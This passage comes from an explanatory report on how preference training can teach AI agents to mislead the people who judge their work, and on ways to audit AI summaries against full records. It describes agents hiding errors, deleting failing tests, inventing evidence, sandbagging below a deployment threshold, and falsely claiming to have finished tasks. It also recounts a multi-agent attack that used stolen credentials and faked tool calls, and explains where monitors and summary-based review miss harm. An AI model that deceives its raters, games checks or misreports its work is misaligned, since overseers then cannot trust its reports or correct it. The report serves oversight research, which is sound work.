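If the installation works half the time, trying it with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the judge values it at 3.5 too. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 3, but the judge values it at 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though the judge thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. Hiding errors earns the higher rating until the judge puts that chance above 5/6. In simulations of this example, the agent's behavior switched where the theory predicted.

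Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its behavior looks better to the judge than the truly best behavior would, and the judge overestimates it by more on average. They borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent intends.

The other failure is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value so that the judge underestimates its performance less. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after installing the driver, for a value of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4, but will correctly value trying the installation with normal logging at −2.5 on average. The judge's greater suspicion stops the agent from hiding errors,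 but RLHF now trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks to the judge like hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under three conditions. The same events must always produce the same log. The behavior that RLHF selects must not be truly best, and the truly best behavior must not be among those that look best to the judge. The result follows from one equation about averages:

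apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate

The behavior RLHF selects has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best behavior, so the left side is larger. On the right, either the overestimate has grown (deceptive inflation) or the underestimate has shrunk (overjustification). The proof covers an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and doesn't give the size of the failure, which could be tiny. It also extends to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

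The theory assumes that the log depends only on the state of the system the agent works on. Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that tell people directly how their work turned out, as an agent does in a closing report. An agent that writes its own report has more ways to look good than one that can only suppress error messages, so their examples may understate the problem for work summaries.

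### Correcting for what the rater believes

If a developer knew that the judge's −2 was an average of 1 and −5, it could try to work backwards to the true values. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, using a learning method that was given the judge's exact beliefs. This method found the truly best behavior in three of the cases, while standard RLHF found it in none.

Two of the cases involved installing NumPy, a Python package, where success normally leaves no message. With a trusting judge, standard RLHF taught the agent to skip the installation. With a skeptical judge, it taught the agent to print a long log that the judge didn't want to read. The corrected method taught the agent to install the package quietly in both cases.

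It did worse on the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only an average of the values of success with and without hidden errors. The learning method can assign a very high value to success with hidden errors, offset it with a low value for ordinary success, and still fit every choice the judge made. More comparisons wouldn't fix this. In one of the two CUDA cases the corrected agent still hid its errors, and Lang and colleagues attributed its success in the other to luck.

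Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback does determine the values, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the learned values. But a developer would still have to find out what each rater believes, and real people don't hold a probability for every possible history of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. For a closing report, a developer might ask raters how likely they think it is that the agent ran the tests.

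### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human raters. They used two kinds of task and small models that are now old, with about 7 billion parameters each:

- The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could consult the passage, but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right.
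- The model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

For the questions, the researchers trained one model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two responses. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

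| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks, so a developer who looked only at approval would have overestimated their progress. The raters were no less careful after training. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

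After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs became harder to read but more often passed the tests raters thought of. One program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the kind of check raters made first.

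When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The researchers also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on these programs, although a similar detector had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

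The model's arguments played a part similar to that of summaries in this experiment, though nobody judged an actual summary. Few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the raters had to rely partly on the model's account of why its answer was right. More time or expertise might have protected them, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary either.

Later evidence doesn't show that preference training always increases dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. It compared six publicly released model versions, some trained only by imitation and others also with DPO. The imitation-only versions gave such fake answers slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule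 out a moderate effect, and the comparison didn't measure whether people were misled.

### Research that survives review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extend the argument to AI agents that do safety research. They examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research have no hidden goals.

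They expect training on human approval to concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This follows almost directly from arithmetic. Suppose reviewers would catch 80 of an agent's 100 mistakes, and training removes 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20. The share of mistakes that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 71%, even though the number they miss is still 20 and the total has fallen to 28. Concentration alone therefore doesn't make the research worse, but it makes a clean review weaker evidence that the remaining mistakes are minor.

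The research gets worse if training replaces visible mistakes with hidden ones, as it replaced honest failures with deleted tests in the coding example. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which accuracy stayed about the same but raters accepted more of the wrong answers. Whether this happens in safety research probably depends on how much of an agent's training has a reliable check, such as a proof or a working program.

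Human researchers also want approval and make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents' work will be harder to review because training optimizes directly for approval and because agents make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry.

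The paper reports no experiments of its own. For evidence about current models, it cites developers' findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents misreport hard work, but they are weak evidence of how many cases a reviewer would miss, because the developers caught all of these.

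Bowkis and colleagues also argue that correct pieces of research can add up to an overconfident conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new agent is safe but all depend on the same assumption about how such agents work. To illustrate how much this can matter with made-up numbers, suppose the agent initially has a 50% chance of scheming, and each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the agent is safe and 30% if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring results would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

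If there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and a scheming agent would look exactly like a safe one in that case, the same ten results leave a 9% chance of scheming. More studies of the same kind could hardly lower that chance. Someone who reads a faithful summary of each paper might still arrive at 1 in 59,000, because each summary may leave out the assumption as too routine to mention.

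Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects such errors over time, but point out that an overoptimistic safety estimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is more convincing for the final estimate than for the research behind it, because other researchers can repeat many of the individual experiments on weaker models, where a mistake does little harm.

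A developer could also base its decision on a few decisive experiments, which would make shared assumptions easier to find. But if an agent picks the experiments, the developer has to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check these studies more easily than the original research, but the score would reward agreement with the original conclusions even when those were wrong, much as labelers in the book experiment rewarded agreement with the lower-level summaries.

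### Rewarding honesty separately

In the coding example, a single rating had to reward both fixing the bug and admitting failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward them separately. After the model answers, it receives an instruction to write a confession that lists everything the answer was supposed to do, analyzes whether it did each of these things, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep the points it gained by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

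OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

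In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at spotting broken rules in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. Eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

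Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that the truth is usually the easiest thing to get a judge to accept. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a lie might again work half the time. But the model can instead show the judge exactly what it did, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than search a whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a lie.

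For well-hidden errors, the same reasoning favors concealment instead. If the judge would notice a concealed fault only 2% of the time but would misunderstand a truthful account of it 10% of the time, keeping quiet earns a good score in 98% of cases and confessing in 90%. OpenAI's letter-writing experiment doesn't test this case, because anyone can confirm the admission by counting the words. A confession about a subtle flaw in a long research project would be a harder test.

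Confessions also depend on what the model knows. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. This suggests the model was rarely hiding errors on purpose, but the method is weakest when the output and the report share a misreading. For example, a model that mistakes a dance for a marriage proposal won't confess the error because it doesn't know it made one.

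Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective. But its confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't give the worrying reason, which was to avoid the threshold.

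A fixed format can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. The researchers gave an automated monitor either the model's confessions or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The monitor did worse with the confessions in many of the tests, though they improved its results in some. Many of these tests checked whether something like a hint had influenced the model, and the confessions aren't designed to reveal that because they report broken instructions.

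Later work suggests that the separate reward matters more than the separate form. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a prompt, with no special training, to ask for a structured self-report in the same response as the answer, and the record repeated the account given in the prose. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, which gives developers a reason to test confessions again after further training. It is a controlled study and doesn't establish how common the problem is in deployed systems.

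Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could have side effects on that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of added weights, which stay off while the model does its main task.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In tests reported in *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four traits, such as making up citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a comparison model with no planted misbehavior gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details largely followed the question. Questions about general tendencies can produce the opposite error. When *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they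 would behave in situations described only in the abstract, their answers understated harmful behavior and barely correlated with what they did. OpenAI's confessions are easier to check because each concerns one finished answer.

Confessions don't stop the agent from deleting the test, because it keeps the full reward for doing so. If the developer used the confession to lower that reward, training would again reward the agent for not confessing. The developer can still use confessions to find tasks where cheating is rewarded and fix the tests or instructions before the next round of training.

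## Checking summaries against the full record

A confession still comes from the model whose work is in question. A person who compares the summary with the full record doesn't have to trust that model, but can seldom read the whole record. Instead, people read a small part of it or have software make the comparison. If they read only the part that a summary flagged, they learn little about the errors that summaries hide.

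### Two levels of summary at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Some misuse of it is visible only across many sessions. A single request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for this kind of misuse. The method has two stages:

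1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning what the user sent and what Claude did in response. This can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, covering the user's intent, any effects in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads up to several hundred of these interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. It breaks down the user's activity by type, analyzes the possible harms and cites representative interactions that a reviewer can open.

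The model also assigns a level of harm, which Anthropic uses to choose what people review. The instructions give examples for each level, but the model is also supposed to flag clearly harmful activity that the examples don't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. A conventional classifier, which scores one interaction at a time for known kinds of harm, could easily miss both the click farm and a harm nobody had listed.

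Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked the first stage by comparing interaction summaries with the originals, using both real traffic and attacks staged by Anthropic's own testers. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale of "yes", "mostly", "partially" and "no". The summaries scored "mostly" or better 96% of the time for accuracy and 98% of the time for completeness. The team considered this good enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful.

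Other developers can't assume they would get the same results, because the accuracy of summaries can vary a lot with the task. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), 64.2% of 120 summaries of video clips captured every legally relevant event, and only 55% were free of factual errors. Video is different material and the standard was stricter, so these results don't suggest that Anthropic's raters were too lenient.

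Even for Anthropic's own traffic, the 98% figure is an average over interactions that were probably mostly harmless, so it doesn't show how often summaries of the harmful interactions were incomplete.

The second stage can make up for some gaps in the first. If 98% of interaction summaries are complete, a usage summary built from 300 of them would include about 6 incomplete ones. These hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because the other 294 show the same pattern, but they could hide a single harmful act.

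### Harm behind a harmless summary

To check the second stage, reviewers first read the usage summary. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model that has misjudged a user may cite only the interactions that fit its conclusion. Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries to be highly reliable indicators of what users were doing.

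However, this workflow mainly checks summaries that flag a problem. If a usage summary described a fraudster as a website tester, the reviewer would have no reason to open the full record and would count the user as harmless.

The team also measured how well the harm levels matched the reviewers' judgments. One measure was recall, the share of harmful cases that the system flags. Suppose the summaries reveal 30 of 50 harmful users. If the system flags those 30 and the reviewers confirm them all, recall measured against the reviewers' judgments is 100%, although the system has caught only 60% of the harmful users.

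The missing test is to read the full records of randomly chosen users whose summaries look harmless. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy concerns and the volume of traffic as reasons not to have people review what a classifier hasn't flagged. The privacy concern is real, since reviewers would read the activity of people who had probably done nothing wrong. Volume is less of an obstacle, because reviewing a few hundred records can put a rough upper limit on how much harm the system misses.

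Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful use Anthropic's team had seen was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Without a random sample, this finding can't show how much harm the team missed.

### Later versions of the method

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a related system for monitoring its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent. For over 90% of employees, a monitoring model checks at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands, along with the actions that led to them. It raises roughly 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarizes the remaining transcripts in stages. A researcher reads these summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

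Anthropic tested the first of these models on transcripts that contained attacks. The model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, and 98% to 100% in two smaller sets from outside researchers. It also caught all five attacks in real transcripts that Anthropic had edited by hand. With a sample that small, a monitor that misses 45% of attacks would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

Anthropic didn't evaluate the filter in this test, and its account doesn't mention testing the summaries either. The filter could still remove an attack that the monitor caught, or a summary could make it look harmless. The 20 transcripts would reveal this only if they included some of those cases.

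Other researchers have adopted the design without testing it much. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reduced each agent run from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then reduced every batch of 36 run summaries to about 10,000 tokens. Another model read the 50 batch summaries and suggested how the agents had changed during training. A missed detail does little harm here, because the output is a hypothesis that researchers can test afterwards. Tian and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's method improved detection is closer to a validation, although it lacks a false alarm rate.

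### How METR read 70,000 messages

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more material than its investigators could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on over 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model:

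1. The model went through all the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behavior each time, such as tampering with logs or deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of text, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. For each kind of behavior, an agent read the entries with the highest ratings and a random selection of the others on the list. It went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.
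3. The researchers read parts of these reports and opened selected passages of the transcripts.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of it for several of the twelve searches. The researchers also had to rely on the agents' accounts of some of the incidents they reported, because they couldn't read the transcripts closely enough to confirm what had happened.

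METR reports that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers didn't notice some of these mistakes for a while, and they expect others remain.

An agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, described as "isolated diagnostics". Another agent's summary of the transcript didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a different agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

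The first search for deception also missed the faked tool calls. The researchers came across some in follow-up work, added a search for tampering, and then found the 96 cases mentioned earlier. A search for "deception" will miss whatever the model doesn't recognize as deception, and nothing in the list of findings will show that cases are missing.

About 5% of the attacking agents were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reporting on copies of itself. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

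The investigation's best check tested whether the transcripts covered all the relevant agents. The researchers randomly selected 100 messages from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and evidence of who wrote another 6. This check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so one can reveal gaps in the other.

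In an earlier version of this test, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts and could trace just 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an author. OpenAI's own search later traced 6. The researchers warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. However, tracing messages shows only whether the record is complete, and the agents' accounts of a complete record can still be wrong.

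METR also had to estimate when each action took place, and tested its estimates on about 139,000 actions with known times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But the known times were often close together, which made those stretches easier to estimate. A test of summaries can mislead in the same way if it mostly covers easy cases.

The researchers think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. They also say that, in the time they had, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible without AI.

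### Auditing approved work

To estimate how many masked errors there are, a developer has to open the record for work that the judge has already approved. Imagine that a judge has approved 9,500 outputs from their summaries alone, and that the developer can afford to check 300 of them in full:

1. The developer draws 300 of the 9,500 at random, without favoring those that look suspicious.
2. An auditor who hasn't seen the summaries judges each output from the full record.
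3. The auditor then reads the summary that the judge saw and decides whether it is faithful.
4. The developer counts how often each combination occurs.

The order of the second and third steps matters, because an auditor who reads "All tests pass" first may look less carefully at the tests. The result might look like this:

| | Faithful summary | Unfaithful summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 276 | 18 | 294 |
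| Output wrong | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

Six errors in 300 is 2%, which suggests about 190 masked errors among the 9,500. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 70 to 410 errors. If the true rate were 4.3%, a sample of 300 would contain six or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.7%, six or more would be about as rare.

The audit needs to cover both the summaries and the outputs. Checking only the summaries would show that 92% are faithful, but not that a quarter of the unfaithful ones hide a wrong output. A developer could find the six errors by checking only the outputs, but wouldn't learn why the judge missed them. If two of the six had faithful summaries, the judge would have approved those outputs despite having the information needed to catch the errors. The number of masked errors would then be about 127, and the judge might need more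 time or training as well as better summaries.

This calculation assumes the auditor makes no mistakes. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, six findings suggest an actual rate of 2.5%, or about 240 errors. False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. If an auditor wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, about 3 of the 6 findings will be false, so a second auditor should check each one.

The developer needs four times as many audits to cut the width of the interval roughly in half. With 24 errors in 1,200 audits, for example, the interval would run from about 1.3% to 3.0%. If each audit takes two hours, the larger sample takes 2,400 hours, compared with 600 for the smaller sample of 300. The smaller sample is enough for many purposes, since it already shows that there are probably at least dozens of masked errors.

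A developer who wants to know how often summaries cause false alarms also needs a sample of rejected work. That sample can be smaller if people already reopen rejected work to repair it.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If p is the true error rate, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

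p = 3 / n

If 300 audits find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below about 1%. That would still allow up to 95 errors among the 9,500 approved outputs.

In one of his later tests, Chu found no invented permissions in 1,130 summaries that agents had written for their own use. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/1,130, or about 0.3%, which Chu also reports. But the AI readers again saw only the 53 summaries that the filter had flagged, so the limit covers only errors that the whole procedure would have found.

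The rule also shows why random audits can't rule out rare disasters. To show that fewer than one output in 1,000 had a masked error, a developer would need about 3,000 audits that found none. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 did would take about 300,000 audits, more than the number of outputs in the example.

### Reading more where errors are costly

If 500 of the 9,500 approved outputs affect payments or passwords, a random sample of 300 will include about 16 of them. Even if all 16 are correct, up to about 17% of the high-stakes outputs could still be wrong.

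The developer could instead audit 150 high-stakes outputs and 150 routine ones. If 6 of the high-stakes outputs and 2 of the routine ones turn out to be wrong, each rate applies only to its own group:

| | Approved | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 500 | 150 | 6 | 20 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 150 | 2 | 120 |
| Total | 9,500 | 300 | 8 | 140 |

Applying the sample's overall error rate of 8 in 300 to all the outputs would give about 253 errors, which is far too high because high-stakes outputs are overrepresented in the sample. The estimate for routine work is less precise because it rests on half as many audits. That loss of precision is worthwhile if a high-stakes error does, say, a hundred times as much harm as a routine one, because the 20 high-stakes errors then matter far more than the 120 routine ones. The developer could also read all 500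 high-stakes outputs.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend this kind of sampling for agent logs. Their example is mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations but be critical to an assessment. They also suggest looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut, and at runs that barely passed or failed.

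Such signs help people find errors quickly, but only the kinds of error that somebody thought to look for. Using them to choose what to check also distorts the estimated error rate unless the developer corrects for it, as in the table. The developer should therefore still choose part of the audit sample at random within each group.

### Automatic checks

Software can compare every summary with its record, which people can do only for a sample. But some of the scores that software computes hardly test faithfulness. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on computer logs, describes a benchmark that rates log summaries partly by how many words they share with a reference text. Replacing "the backup succeeded" with "the backup failed" barely changes such a score. The benchmark also measures correctness on specific tasks, which is more useful to someone who has to act on the summary.

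One way to test faithfulness is to split the summary into claims and have a model look for evidence for each one in the record. For the office worker's lease, this should catch an invented requirement that the landlord consent to the tenant leaving. The statement "a fee may apply" would probably pass, because the lease contains a fee. The test would miss the omission if the summary left out the fee entirely, because there would be no claim to check.

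Splitting can also separate a claim from its context. In the task where Ben Mehta approved a change and later withdrew his approval, the log supports the claim "Mehta approved the change", but the checker has to keep reading to find the withdrawal.

Small error rates add up across claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a summary with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. At 1%, the chance is still 18%. Developers may respond by making the checker more lenient, which lets more invented claims through.

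Another method is to have a model answer the same questions from the summary and from the full record, then compare the answers. A question based on a lease summary, such as "Whose consent does the tenant need?", can reveal a requirement that isn't in the lease. But if the summary omits a charge, the question about it has to come from the lease, such as "What does the tenant pay for leaving without written notice?" The answer from the lease is two months' rent, while the summary gives no answer or only "a fee".

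A ninety-page lease could raise hundreds of questions, and a good two-page summary would leave most unanswered, so the developer has to choose the questions that the judgment depends on. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) uses a short fixed list for customer support. Human reviewers and a model judge recorded whether each summary stated the customer's problem, the support agent's promises and the main solutions. They also checked the summaries against the original conversations for truthfulness.

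A fixed list of questions turns some omissions into a definite "no", but it can't cover problems its author didn't expect. Averaging the answers also hides which one failed. On a three-question list, a summary that leaves out a promised refund but passes the other two questions would still score 67%, even if the judge needed to know about the refund.

The third method is to verify citations. *TreeReader* (2025) describes a tool that summarizes academic papers section by section and attaches a source reference to each key point, so readers can open the original text. A person or model can then check whether the passage exists and supports the point. This works well for catching invented claims and misreadings, if the reference leads to the original rather than another summary. For an agent's report, the checker may also need the agent's log, as with the Volkswagen page that an agent cited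 without opening.

A correct citation can still be unrepresentative. A usage summary might accurately cite three harmless sessions but leave out a fourth in which the same user stole passwords.

This is roughly what each method can catch:

| Method | Inventions | Softening | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each claim against the record | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Ask questions drawn from the summary | Usually | Sometimes | No |
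| Ask questions drawn from the record | Rarely | If the question asks for the detail | If the question covers the missing fact |
| Verify citations | Usually | Sometimes | No |

In 2026 results from Fox and colleagues, the more sensitive version of their fact-listing method caught about 37% of flawed clinical notes, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

If 100 of 1,000 notes were flawed, a check with these rates would flag 37 of them along with about 56 sound notes. The other 63 flawed notes would pass. Flawed notes would make up 6.9% of those that pass, down from 10% before the check, a modest improvement that would require people to look through 93 flagged notes. Rates for contracts or agent logs could be different, so a developer would have to measure them on its own material.

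Dubois and colleagues also advise checking automatic searches by hand. In their example, they searched the logs of a cybersecurity test for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find cases where a model had refused a task. The search found a few, but when they read transcripts themselves, they saw clear refusals that used none of the search words.

### Testing whether people understand the work

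An audit can also examine the people who approved the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* for companies that use AI to develop AI. They worry that people at these companies approve work they no longer understand, and they cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that its definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve this work but not to understand it.

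In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. Even if the work consists of hundreds of agent runs, whoever directed it and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditors study the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam.

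The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyze it or produce answers. Different members can explain different aspects, as long as every important one is covered. The auditors also look for evidence that the team had this understanding when they approved the work, since they could otherwise learn it just for the meeting.

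Bodkin and colleagues expect a deep understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that yet.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a smaller gap, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything. The proposal includes no penalties for individuals, partly so that people have less reason to cheat.

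A developer might approve a change after reading "All tests pass" when the agent had deleted the failing test. If an auditor then asks how the agent fixed the bug, the developer probably won't be able to explain it. The audit would catch this even if the fix happened to be good, because it tests whether the developer had grounds for approving it.

But a developer may know a program well and still overlook a subtle bug, and someone who learned about the program from a faulty summary may explain it fluently but incorrectly. Auditors who have studied the code itself should notice the error. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare, provided they understand the material well enough to justify their own conclusions. If the auditors and the team both learned about the code from the same model, they could share its mistake.

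The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. A team that passed 17 random audits could still have a failure rate of about 16%. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than an isolated gap. When failures are rare, the authors suggest using warning signs to choose some of the work to audit.

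Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence that people are paying less attention by analyzing code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Their main comparison excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for changes without it. The share of changes without detectable AI use that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%. Reviewers may be looking less closely, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest, but long and repetitive code may also need fewer comments per line.

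They also cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who learned without it. In another experiment they cite, people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision, so the prospect of an audit might itself improve reviews.

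No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading rules as immature. Few outside experts know enough to conduct the audits, and those who do may depend on the companies for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which failure has no binding consequences. Such a pilot could also check a random sample of each team's approved work against the full record, to see whether teams that understand their work less well approve more masked errors.

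## Planting known errors to test the whole scheme

An auditor who opens 300 approved outputs at random may find six errors or none, and can't be sure how many they missed. A developer can avoid this problem by taking outputs it knows to be correct, putting one error into each, and sending them through the usual process, in which a model summarizes each output and a judge approves or rejects it. Every approval is then a missed error. The test measures how well the process catches errors of the planted kind, but not how often the model makes errors by itself.

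Software engineers have checked their tests this way since the 1970s. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and see whether any test fails.

A judge who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so besides counting rejections, the developer has to know what the judge would have said about the same output without the error.

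### Faults at a support desk

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent has seven tools, including ones for looking up an order and issuing a refund. A written procedure requires it to confirm that the customer is eligible before it refunds anything. The software doesn't enforce the procedure, so the agent can skip the check and still issue the refund.

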